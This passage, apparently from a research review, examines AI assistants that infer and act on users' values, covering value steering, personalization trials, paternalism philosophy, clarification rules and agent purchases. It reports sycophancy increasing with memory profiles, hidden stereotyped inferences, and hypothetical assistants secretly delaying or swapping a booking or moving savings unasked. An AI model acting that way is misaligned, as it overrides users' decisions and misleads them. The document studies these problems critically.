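A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly each reply expressed each value. The match in the table below is the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's scores, counting only the values relevant to the dilemma, with 1 being a perfect match. GPT-4o also rated how well each reply's reasoning supported its recommendation.

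| What steered the reply | Match, Llama 3.1 8B | Match, Qwen3 8B | Match, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Logic, Llama (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 3.95 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 3.81 |
| Selected values in the prompt, plus activation steering | 0.48 | 0.54 | Not tested | 3.16 |
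| Selected values in the prompt, plus adapters | 0.52 | 0.59 | Not tested | 3.41 |

Demographic information made almost no difference, which is a good reason not to use it as a substitute for values. A few relevant values worked better than the whole profile on all three models, but this advantage seems to depend heavily on telling the model which values to play down. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed the lower-priority values from the prompt in a smaller test on Llama, the match fell from 0.36 to 0.30, about the same as with the full profile. A model told that Paul cares about independence and caring would therefore do better if it were also told that, of the values at stake, he cares relatively little about tradition and security.

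The match is also a narrow measure. The system prompts a model to express certain values, and another model checks whether the reply expresses them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose this approach because a reply's other qualities may influence users' judgments of whether it reflects their values. Their concern is reasonable, given how readily people accepted the Osaka android's guesses, but the approach leaves users' opinions of the advice out of the main results.

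In a follow-up study, 51 people rated how strongly replies expressed particular values, on a scale of 1 to 6. They gave the selected values an average of 4.62 when the prompt had named them and 4.44 when the model had no profile. Their ratings of other values hardly changed. People could detect the steering, but the difference was small, partly because replies to a dilemma about independence tend to discuss independence anyway. The study tested only prompting, so people might notice more with the stronger methods.

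Steering also lowered the logic ratings, although perhaps by less than the table shows. When 52 people rated a sample of the replies with the same instructions as GPT-4o, they gave 4.10 to replies generated without a profile, 4.04 to those with selected values in the prompt and 3.88 to those generated with adapters as well. GPT-4o gave the last group only 3.41. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that GPT-4o marks down replies for favoring values such as achievement, despite instructions not to. The human ratings are noisy too, since two people rating the same reply agreed only slightly.

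All of these results start from people's own questionnaire answers. If an assistant inferred Paul's profile from his chats, errors in the profile would add to errors in the steering, so its replies would probably match his values less well.

### Users with unusual priorities

The method works better for some people than for others. With selected values in its prompt, Gemini reached a match of 0.42 for users whose top value was concern for all people, but only 0.26 for those whose top value was dominance. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that models are cautious and prosocial by default, so they express values such as power less easily.

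The gap was already there without a profile, when the match was 0.15 for the first group and −0.08 for the second. Steering improved the match slightly more for people who valued dominance, but not enough to close the gap. On Gemini, the match improved least for people who put achievement first, from 0.13 to 0.32.

These figures also show that an assistant without a profile isn't neutral. In one published example, a user has won a six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors. But three older neighbors depend on the user for medicine deliveries and rides, and a sister with newborn twins relies on help with late-evening feeding. Without a profile, the model advised staying. When told that the user ranked achievement and self-direction high, every version of the model advised going. The best argument for giving an assistant a profile is that it may otherwise apply its own priorities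 instead of the user's.

However, part of the contrast comes from the instructions. Poole and Jahanbakhsh told the model to take a clear side in two to four sentences, even if the choice was close. They did not test an assistant that set out the downsides of each choice or asked the user a question. Such an assistant might avoid imposing its own priorities without a profile.

Most conversations also don't need the method. In a sample of 10,000 opening messages to chatbots, a language model classified only 92 as requests for personal advice and identified a conflict between values in 23 of those. Poole and Jahanbakhsh consider this a conservative estimate because conflicts can also emerge later in a conversation or in other kinds of request.

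### Side effects of steering

Steering a model toward one value usually shifts others. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured this by asking four models to judge actions in everyday scenes before and after steering. Two interventions that changed the target value by similar amounts could differ in how much they shifted other values, although the differences between prompts were modest. A developer who checked only the target value would miss these differences.

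Such shifts are sometimes welcome. Poole and Jahanbakhsh rely on Schwartz's circle to influence more values with two vectors, since a push toward one value should also move a reply toward its neighbors and away from its opposites. Chen and Shen treat any unintended shift as a drawback. For Paul, either view could be right. Self-direction is next to stimulation, so steering toward independence might also make the reply more enthusiastic about risk and novelty. That would suit him if he enjoys both, but not if he wants to be his own boss and have a quiet life.

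Side effects can also extend beyond values. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained eight models to express one of 15 traits, including honesty, empathy, creativity and deception. These traits describe a model's replies, not its users' priorities, but the training method resembled the one used for Poole and Jahanbakhsh's adapters.

Training for some traits also strengthened related ones. For example, training for creativity also produced more talk of innovation. Models trained for empathy or honesty refused harmful requests more often, while those trained for creativity refused less often than even those trained for violence or deception. Training for any of the 15 traits made the models more validating toward the user, so an adapter meant to make advice reflect Paul's independence might also make the assistant too ready to praise his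 plan. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so those tests wouldn't have revealed these changes in behavior.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, found a more serious effect when they trained Llama 2 on 154 value profiles. The original model had a 17% probability of producing toxic text when given sentence openings likely to provoke it, compared with 31% for the trained models. The training data contained almost no toxic text, so the models were not just copying it. When the values were put in the prompt instead, the probability was about 18%.

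Those results probably overstate the danger for most users today. Llama 2 is a small model from 2023. Fourteen of the profiles were artificial extremes, such as caring only about power. The other 140 belonged to real people, but Choi and colleagues chose them because they resembled those extremes. Fine-tuning can also do harm whatever its purpose. Training the same model to summarize dialogues made it describe disfavored groups negatively even more often than training it on values did.

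Choi and colleagues found that models behaved more safely when told to disregard the values associated with a risk. This precaution is easy to take, but it would make answers less personalized for users who rank those values highly.

### Does personalized advice help people?

A reply can match someone's values without helping them. The larger trials of AI advice measure effects on people, but they personalize the advice with other information and don't isolate the effect of values.

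In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. For half of those who discussed a problem, the model had their demographic details, their answers to questionnaires on mood and well-being, and background on the problem itself. Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of this half said they had followed the advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose advice wasn't personalized.

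People who had received personalized advice also reported slightly better well-being at that point than those given general advice, but no better than people who had chatted about their hobbies. Discussing a problem had lowered well-being at first, and Luettgau and colleagues think personalization more likely offset this drop than produced a real benefit. The participants reported their own behavior, so some may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted them to say so.

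Getting slightly more people to follow advice helps only if the advice is good. People in the trial followed high-stakes suggestions about as often as trivial ones. If personalization makes Paul more likely to act on a reply, it will also make him more likely to act on a mistaken one.

Well-being may be too broad a measure to detect better advice. One conversation about a career can improve a decision without making anyone measurably happier three weeks later, and Paul might feel worse for months after a choice he would still defend in ten years. The trial found that personalized advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies, but the advice may still have improved people's decisions.

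Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a longer trial at Google DeepMind, reported in *Tailored to you*. For five days, 992 people discussed their relationships with a model that had either no information about them, a memory of their earlier sessions, or a summary of a long survey they had filled in. The survey covered their lives, hobbies and psychological characteristics, so the summary was closer to a value profile than the information used in the UK trial.

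People rated both personalized models as knowing them much better than the ordinary model did, but not as more useful, competent or appropriate. They also reported no greater confidence in their own abilities at the end. They found all three models more useful as the days went by, so familiarity evidently improved their opinion of the advice more than personalization did.

After the first session, people were also less inclined to take advice from the personalized models, though the difference had narrowed considerably by the fifth day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that seems to know its user too soon can feel intrusive. But on the first day, the model with memory had no stored information about its users. It had only instructions on how to personalize, so those instructions may have been the cause.

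The two trials seem to disagree on whether personalization makes people more receptive, but they measured different things. Luettgau and colleagues asked what people had done weeks after one conversation, while Akbulut and colleagues asked for their reactions after each session. The UK model had background on the particular problem, which may also matter. Knowing that Paul's father has a buyer for the store would probably improve advice more than knowing that Paul ranks tradition low.

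People's opinion of advice is a poor guide to its effect. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 572 people took part, on how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants who consulted GPT-5.5 rated its advice as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than those advised by a human rated theirs. But the GPT-5.5 group gave the charity an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant.

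The model had no profile of anyone in this experiment, but it still adapted to the people it talked to. When asked directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested a donation in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. A few minutes of conversation can therefore move a model a long way toward its user's position without any stored values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's baseline model had only a single message to answer, so their results don't show how much a profile adds once a user has had a chance to explain.

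### Matching values and improving decisions

Someone making a decision needs accurate facts and a fair account of the risks, as well as advice that fits their priorities. In the residency example, the user wrote that other people could take over the neighbors' deliveries and the help with the twins, but that it would be a scramble and might cause some real harm. The reply steered by the prompt alone said there seemed to be arrangements in place. In reflecting the user's ranking of achievement over caring, it made the situation sound better than the user had described it.

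Playing down low-ranked values carries a similar risk. Paul still needs an income, even though he ranks personal security low. Telling the model to give security less weight improves the match, but it could remove a warning he needs, such as how long his savings would last while he looks for customers. A friend who knew Paul well might bring up money because he is unlikely to think of it himself.

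One solution would be to use the profile only for judging the options, not for describing the facts. The assistant would tell every user in Paul's position what the store earns, what new furniture makers typically earn and what his father could do if he left. It would then use Paul's values to suggest which of these facts might matter most to him. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method doesn't separate the two tasks, because the same steered model describes the situation and recommends a choice.

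Testing whether this or any other use of a profile improves decisions would require a different kind of trial. Researchers could recruit people who face a real choice like Paul's and randomly assign them to an assistant with their value profile, one without it, or one that begins by asking what matters to them. Before participants decided, the researchers could check whether each one understood the main risks and had considered more than one option. A year later, they could ask participants whether they would make the same choice again. People tend to justify choices they can't undo, so Paul's answer would be more informative alongside a record of what he knew about his savings, the store and his father's plans when he chose.

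## What should a system do when a request conflicts with the values it has inferred?

Paul only asked for advice, so his assistant could use what it knew of his values without going against an instruction. Suppose instead that Ruth has mentioned saving for a house about thirty times in the past year. She has compared mortgages and decided against a new sofa to save for the deposit. One evening in April she writes, "Book us the Lisbon trip, the one for $4,800."

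Her request is clear, but the assistant has inferred from her earlier remarks that the house matters more to her than travel. Her message doesn't show whether she has had a bonus, has decided that the house can wait, or has just come home from a terrible shift and will regret the booking by Friday.

### Six possible responses

| Response | If Ruth has thought it through | If she has not |
|---|---|---|
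| Book the trip | She gets what she asked for | She spends money she wanted for the house |
| Book it and mention the house | She reads an unnecessary sentence | She notices the conflict and can cancel if the fare allows |
| Ask before booking | She answers an unnecessary question | She can change her mind for free |
| Delay without telling her | The price may rise while she thinks she has a booking | The impulse may pass |
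| Refuse | She has to book it herself | She may drop the idea or book it elsewhere |
| Book a cheaper trip instead | She gets a holiday she didn't choose | She spends less, on a holiday she didn't choose |

If the assistant refuses, Ruth at least knows about it and can go to a travel site. If it secretly delays the booking or substitutes a cheaper trip, it takes the decision away from her before she can object. If it offered to hold the booking until the morning, she could decide whether to wait.

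Mentioning the house might keep Ruth at home, because an assistant's advice can affect what people do. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned some to talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. Its advice changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending. The assistant might also mention the house because models tend to recommend thrift, whatever Ruth's priorities are.

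### Mill and the unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use its power against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for that adult's own good. One of his reasons was that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders do, and outsiders who interfere tend to rely on general assumptions that may not fit the case. He also thought that people develop their abilities by making choices. He allowed reasoning and pleading with someone, so the assistant could tell Ruth that the trip would cost a third of her savings. If she still wanted to go, it should book the trip.

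Mill made an exception for mistakes. If someone is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe, and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn them and let them decide. Ruth would be making a similar mistake if $4,800 were the price per person and she had taken it for the total, and the assistant should then stop and tell her. But preferring Lisbon to an earlier move isn't a mistake about the facts.

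Mill's argument that people know their own circumstances best is weaker when an assistant can see Ruth's bank balance and remembers everything she has written. But the assistant still knows only what she has told it or let it see, so it may not know that a friend's illness or a talk with her mother has changed her plans. Mill's principle also doesn't settle what an assistant owes its user, because it restricts the use of power over people, and an assistant that declines to book a trip leaves Ruth free to book it elsewhere.

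Another difficulty is that people increasingly ask AI to judge for them. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study of 68,000 prompts from public collections, found that people's use of language models as authorities on subjective personal questions grew between 2023 and 2026. If Ruth had written "Should I go? Just decide for me", a system that followed her instruction would have made the judgment that Mill wanted to leave to her.

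### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) offers another way to describe Ruth's conflict. Wanting a trip is a first-order desire. People also have second-order desires, which are desires about which first-order desires they have or act on. Frankfurt's example is an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire, even if he ends up taking it.

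If Ruth resembles the unwilling addict, an assistant that books the trip serves a desire she wishes were weaker. Her thirty remarks about a house aren't evidence of this, because they show only that she wants a house, which is another first-order desire. A message such as "I always spend my savings when I'm miserable, and I hate it" would be better evidence. People may not form such an attitude until someone shows them their own behavior. Cheng and colleagues analyzed chat histories donated by 52 people, many of whom had been unaware of how they relied on AI for personal judgments. They were dissatisfied with that reliance after seeing the analysis, so an assistant couldn't have found the dissatisfaction in their earlier chats.

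Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that second-order desires are still only desires, so it isn't obvious why they should have more authority than others. Ruth might disapprove of both her urge to travel and the thrift she learned from her mother. Frankfurt later emphasized the desires a person wholeheartedly identifies with, but an assistant would find those even harder to detect. Frankfurt's theory is also about free will and doesn't address when anyone else may intervene. It gives the assistant a reason to ask Ruth which desire she wants to act on, but doesn't justify choosing for her.

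### Paternalism with and without consent

Gerald Dworkin's entry on paternalism in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* defines it as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, in the belief that this will make them better off. Failing to act can count as interference. If the assistant secretly delayed Ruth's booking for the sake of her house, it would meet all three conditions. Asking her a question would not normally interfere with her autonomy.

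Dworkin distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. Weak paternalists interfere when people choose means that would defeat their own ends, while strong paternalists also interfere with ends they consider mistaken. Ruth may have two ends, buying a house and taking a holiday with her children while they are young. Blocking the trip because it would set back the house purchase is weak paternalism only if she ranks the house higher. An assistant that blocked it would have to assume this ranking, and if the assumption was wrong, it would be overriding one of her ends instead of correcting her choice of means.

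In his earlier article "Paternalism" (1972), Dworkin argued that rational people might agree in advance to some limits on their freedom, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Ruth could do the same by telling her assistant in January to hold any purchase over $1,000 for a day. The assistant would then have her consent to hold the Lisbon booking in April, even if she found the delay annoying. Without that instruction, it would have to imagine what she would have agreed to, which could be almost anything.

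By April, Ruth may have good reasons she couldn't foresee in January to override her advance instruction, such as a fare that expires at midnight. She should probably be able to cancel the hold, but a hold she can cancel with one tap will do little to restrain an impulse. Dworkin also placed a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict another person's liberty. He favored alternatives that don't restrict it, and asking a question is usually one of them.

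### Nudges

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended nudges, which predictably change people's behavior through the way a choice is presented, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the economic incentives. The purpose is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Ruth's assistant could list refundable fares first, or show her house fund next to the total. Thaler and Sunstein point out that some influence is unavoidable. Ruth's assistant, for example, has to list the fares in some order.

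The economist Robert Sugden questions whether people have the settled judgments that this standard requires. In "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" (2016), he, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux argued that behavioral economists imagine a rational agent inside each person, whose true preferences would appear if someone removed the person's errors. They found no good psychological grounds for believing in this agent. If they are right, there may be no fact about whether Ruth truly prefers the house. She may lean toward it on Monday, when she pays the rent, and toward Lisbon on Friday. An assistant that nudges her toward the house is choosing her Monday preference over her Friday one and treating that choice as hers.

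This criticism is strong against nudges that rely on inferred values, but weaker when the user has set a goal. Sunstein replied to Sugden in 2018 that people often have clear goals, and that a nudge can help them much as a GPS helps a driver. If Ruth asked the assistant to help her save $20,000 by December, showing her progress would help her judge the trip by a standard she chose. But an assistant that hid the cheapest nonstop flight on the second page would exploit her inattention, even if it did so to protect her savings.

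### When to ask

A question is compatible with all of these positions, but it takes up Ruth's time. Suppose the assistant is about to act on its best guess at what she wants. The guess is right with probability *p*, acting on a wrong guess costs *L*, and asking costs *C*. If her answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *C*

The left side is the average loss from acting without asking. Suppose the Lisbon fare is nonrefundable and the assistant is 95% sure that Ruth would stand by the booking. If it is wrong, she loses $4,800, so the average loss is 0.05 × $4,800, or $240. A question that costs her $2 worth of time and irritation is well worth asking. The assistant should book without asking only if it is at least about 99.96% sure.

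Suppose Ruth orders butter and the assistant infers from her thrift that she wants the store's own brand. It is only 70% sure, and the wrong butter would spoil $3 worth of croissants. The average loss from guessing is 0.30 × $3, or $0.90, less than the $2 cost of asking. The assistant should order the store brand without asking, although it is far less confident in this inference than in the one about the trip.

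Being able to undo a mistake also matters. If Ruth could cancel the trip within 24 hours for a full refund, a wrong booking might cost her only $10 in trouble, if she noticed in time. The average loss would be $0.50, so the assistant could book the trip and tell her when the refund expires.

The rule holds the burden of a question constant, but the thirtieth question of the day is more annoying than the first. People who receive too many requests for approval may also start accepting them without reading, and then their answers no longer show what they want. Waiting for an answer can also do harm, for example if the fare goes up while Ruth is asleep.

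Some losses are hard to quantify. If an assistant wrongly messages a user's sister to call off a family visit, an apology may not undo the damage. Good average results also do little for someone who suffers a rare disaster. A developer might therefore require confirmation for certain acts, such as deleting files or sending money to a new recipient, regardless of the calculated expected loss.

The assistant's estimate of *p* may also be poor, since a model can be very confident and still wrong, as in the study by Yun and colleagues. If an assistant is right only 70% of the time when it is 95% sure, the average loss from booking the nonrefundable trip is $1,440 rather than $240.

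Finally, the formula leaves out Ruth's right to decide. If the assistant became certain that she would regret the trip, the formula would let it withhold the booking without asking her. Mill would object to that no matter how certain the assistant was. The formula is safer if the assistant uses it only to choose between carrying out her request immediately and asking her first.

### Estimating what a question is worth

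*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a working method based on a more general version of this rule. Tan Zhi-Xuan co-wrote both this paper and the critique of preferentism.

REVOIR has a language model propose several things the user might mean and rate how well each fits the conversation. It then has the model write possible questions, simulate the user's answers, and estimate how good the assistant's best action would be after each answer. The value of asking is

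*V*(ask) = E[value of acting after the answer] − cost of the question − cost of the answer

REVOIR asks the user only if *V*(ask), the value of asking, is higher than the value of acting immediately. An answer that wouldn't change the assistant's action adds nothing to the value of asking. When the user can respond to a mistake, the value of acting also includes what the assistant would learn from the correction.

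The researchers tested REVOIR on two tasks. In the first, assistants answered questions from a collection of 2,000 ambiguous ones, and a language model played the user. Two common alternatives to REVOIR choose clarifying questions by how much they reduce uncertainty. With GPT-5.4-mini, when the assistant's first answer ended the conversation, these alternatives gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. With a smaller model, only REVOIR needed less clarification overall when the user could correct a wrong answer, because it sometimes let the user do so instead of asking first. Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification once its reasoning effort was above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think such models use the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to check whether they have understood the question.

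In the second task, an assistant in a simulated home had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as nondairy milk or drinks served first. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of the preferences of users like those in its examples and 56.0% for new kinds of user. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR even scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. The test barely penalized questions, so REVOIR asked few mainly because it predicted that further answers would make little difference to the meal.

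The users in both tasks were simulated, and real people give vaguer answers and get tired of questions. REVOIR also evaluates the benefit of only one question at a time, so it may miss a question that is useful only because it leads to another. Most importantly for Ruth, the experiments involved unclear requests. "Somewhere warm in May" would suit the method well, because the assistant could list several places she might mean. "Book us the Lisbon trip" is clear, but she may not be glad she said it. REVOIR could include that doubt among its guesses, but its result would then depend on the model's estimate of how good a holiday is for her compared with a house.

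### What developers tell their models

Developers also specify how far they want their models to look beyond a user's words. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith, and others) is Anthropic's main description of the character and behavior it wants Claude to have. Anthropic wants Claude to consider users' deeper goals and long-term well-being as well as their immediate requests, but without assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

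OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines human agency. The German trade site KIberblick covers the new rules on memory and context in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

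| Issue | Anthropic's text for Claude | OpenAI's text for its GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| Looking beyond the words | Consider deeper goals and well-being without being paternalistic | Consider how users might respond to overlooked consequences or time to reflect |
| A clear request that seems unwise | Voice concerns, but respect users' decisions about their own lives | Help users reflect, but don't treat a predicted decision as one they have made |
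| Uncertain inferences | Ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous | Separate what users said from what the model inferred; never let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank |
| Costly or sensitive acts | Avoid severe or irreversible harm, but don't check in more than necessary on simple tasks | State the assumption or ask |
| Incomplete help | Never pass off a weaker effort as the best possible | Explain fully and accurately how context affected an answer |

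Both texts rule out secretly booking Ruth a cheaper trip, and both allow the assistant to mention her house. They differ more on whether it should ask before booking. OpenAI's text emphasizes costly acts, which favors asking before a $4,800 purchase. Askell and Carlsmith reserve clarifying questions for genuine ambiguity, and Ruth's request isn't ambiguous. But they also tell Claude to attend to a user's deeper goals, so it could reasonably raise the conflict before spending the money.

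Some cases remain hard under either approach. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they help little with hard cases. KIberblick describes one of the new examples, in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if a recipient's bank details have changed, as almost anyone would want. A harder case would be Ruth's January instruction to hold large purchases, followed by an impatient "just book it" in April. Both are explicit instructions, so the rule against overriding instructions with inferences doesn't decide between them.

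The texts also set goals for models, which models don't always meet. OpenAI tested its models against an earlier Model Spec and reported compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover all kinds of behavior, so they don't show how often a model lets an inference about a user override a request.

### Agents that spend money and send messages

If a chatbot wrongly assumes that Ruth would rather save money, she can ignore its advice, but an agent with access to her accounts could act on the same assumption and cancel her booking. Fortune reported in "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse..." that OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2, 2026. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects.

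Access of this kind raises *L*, the loss from acting wrongly, and often makes the act harder to undo. It also adds steps that the user doesn't see. To arrange the Lisbon trip, an agent might choose the flights, pay a deposit, email Ruth's manager about the dates and ask her sister to feed the cat. An inference about thrift could affect every step. For example, the agent might book a six-hour layover to save $90. Even if Ruth later changed her mind and got a refund, the email to her manager would already have been sent.

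If such an agent asked about every step, it would be more work to use than a travel site. It could instead prepare everything first, then show Ruth the flights, the total and the drafts of both emails for a single approval. She could also set standing limits, such as letting it spend up to $100 without asking but never write to her employer. She would then have actually consented to the agent acting within these limits, so its actions would not be paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, and fewer decisions would depend on its guesses.

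Dots can also act without waiting for a request, which removes a safeguard. OpenAI's rule that inferred preferences never override explicit instructions protects Ruth only when she has given an instruction. If an agent notices her interest in a house and moves $500 into a savings account, it might not contradict anything she has said, and she may find out only when the money isn't there to pay the rent. The agent should need her permission before acting like this, even if it is right that she wants the house.

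## What harm follows when the inferred picture is wrong or changes the user?

Ruth could easily miss a wrong inference that only affects her assistant's advice, because she never sees the advice she would otherwise have received. By contrast, if an agent moved $500 of her savings without asking, she would see it on her bank statement. The assistant's inference may rest on a stereotype or on something that was true two years ago. Even an accurate picture of her values can do harm if it makes the assistant too agreeable, or if years of advice based on it change what she values.

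### Filling the gaps with stereotypes

A model that knows little about a user can fill the gaps with what it associates with people of a certain age, gender or background. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested how readily three small open models do this, using 14,000 conversations built from templates. A simulated user said hello, sometimes stating their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, and then asked for advice six times. Each request mentioned a food, drink, hobby or character trait. In some conversations all six items were neutral, and in others all six were stereotypes of one group, such as miso soup for Asian people.

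The researchers then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to see which group the model had assigned to the user. When users of Google's Gemma 2 hadn't stated their race, the probe classified them as Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of those containing Asian stereotypes. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the share rose from zero to 24.6%.

Direct questions rarely revealed these assumptions. When the simulated user asked a question like "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers. But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian things asked for a story about a festival from their culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Stating an identity helped, but Llama's probe still gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations in which users had stated their gender and then mentioned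 interests associated with another gender.

Few real users would supply six stereotypes in a row, and larger models may behave differently. The study also covers demographic groups rather than values, but a wrong guess about a group could easily lead to a wrong guess about values. If a model assumed Ruth was much older than she is because she bakes and saves carefully, it might also overestimate how much she cares about tradition.

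Such assumptions can make replies worse. In one test in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), models judged who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. Any clue to the user's identity reduced accuracy, by up to seven percentage points, and accuracy could be over five points lower for non-binary users than for men. The differences between Black and White users sometimes reversed depending on whether users stated their race or the conversation only implied it, so a developer who tested only one kind of clue could miss the problem. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a useful check that compares film recommendations after pairs of conversations that differ only in such clues.

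As a remedy, Neplenbroek and colleagues used the probe to push the model's activations toward the group the user had stated, much as Poole and Jahanbakhsh pushed replies toward a value. By the end of the conversation, the models treated the stated group as the most likely one in more than 77% of cases. For users who had stated nothing, the researchers pushed toward "no information" instead. This did not help people who would rather not say who they are, because the models' answers generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

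*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested models that take speech as input. Disclosing the speaker's demographics to them improved personalization when users had asked for it, but also increased stereotyped behavior when demographics were irrelevant.

### Letting users see and correct the picture

If asking a model doesn't reveal its assumptions about the user, a separate display might. Chen, Wu and colleagues built one called TalkTuner, described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). It uses probes to read a Llama 2 model's assumptions about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and shows them beside the chat with a confidence percentage for each. All four start as "unknown" and change during the conversation. Users can correct an entry and have the model regenerate its reply.

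Nineteen people used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise program. After six turns, its inferences about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. One man discovered that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses because it had inferred he was a woman.

The controls also let participants see how the assumptions changed the advice. When one participant set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three found that the chatbot gave more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. One woman said it made her sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's assumptions about them, but overall, participants strongly wanted to see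 them (6.11 out of 7) and to have the controls (6.00). Most were students or researchers with a background in science or technology, so other users might find the display less appealing or harder to use.

People know their age and gender, so they can check whether a system has inferred them correctly. They are less certain how much they value security compared with independence, so a display of inferred values needs to include evidence. Yun and colleagues showed participants a graph of what seemed to matter to them, with links to the evidence in their chats. But a fluent explanation can persuade users that a wrong inference is right, as happened to one participant, and their approval then makes the error look like a confirmed fact.

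A safer display would show Ruth her own words before any conclusion. If the entry "values security" was based on three questions about mortgages, she could see how weak the evidence was and might remember that she had asked two of them for her brother. A confidence level would help only if it were reliable. Adding a second possible explanation, such as "or she wants a garden", might convey the uncertainty better.

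*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends separating what users said from what the system concluded, and linking each reply to the memories behind it. The links would be especially useful because few people will check a long list of memories they didn't create. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and, like Dash and colleagues, found that users had rarely asked for them, even though OpenAI told users on its help page at the time, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". A right to delete memories gives users little control if they don't know what the system has saved. With a link under a reply, Ruth could find the wrong entry when it affected her.

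### Telling users what fits their views

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for their ordinary questions over two weeks. They then gave five models ten personal disputes and asked whether the user had been wrong. All ten came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer at fault. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

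The models answered with no information about the student, with the student's full conversations, or with a memory profile that summarized them.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no information | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
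| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three of the five models, a short profile increased sycophancy much more than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize, which may have caused much of the increase. How well a model understood the student's personality made no significant difference. Three models became more sycophantic even after reading unrelated conversations with no personal details. The results for GPT-5.1 show that a profile doesn't have to have this effect.

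Accuracy mattered more for politics. Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, and students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Giving the models access to a student's conversations did not change the match on average, but it was closer when the model had inferred the student's politics accurately. Correcting a profile would therefore not prevent this harm and could make it worse. If Ruth fixed an entry about her politics, the explanations she received might challenge her less.

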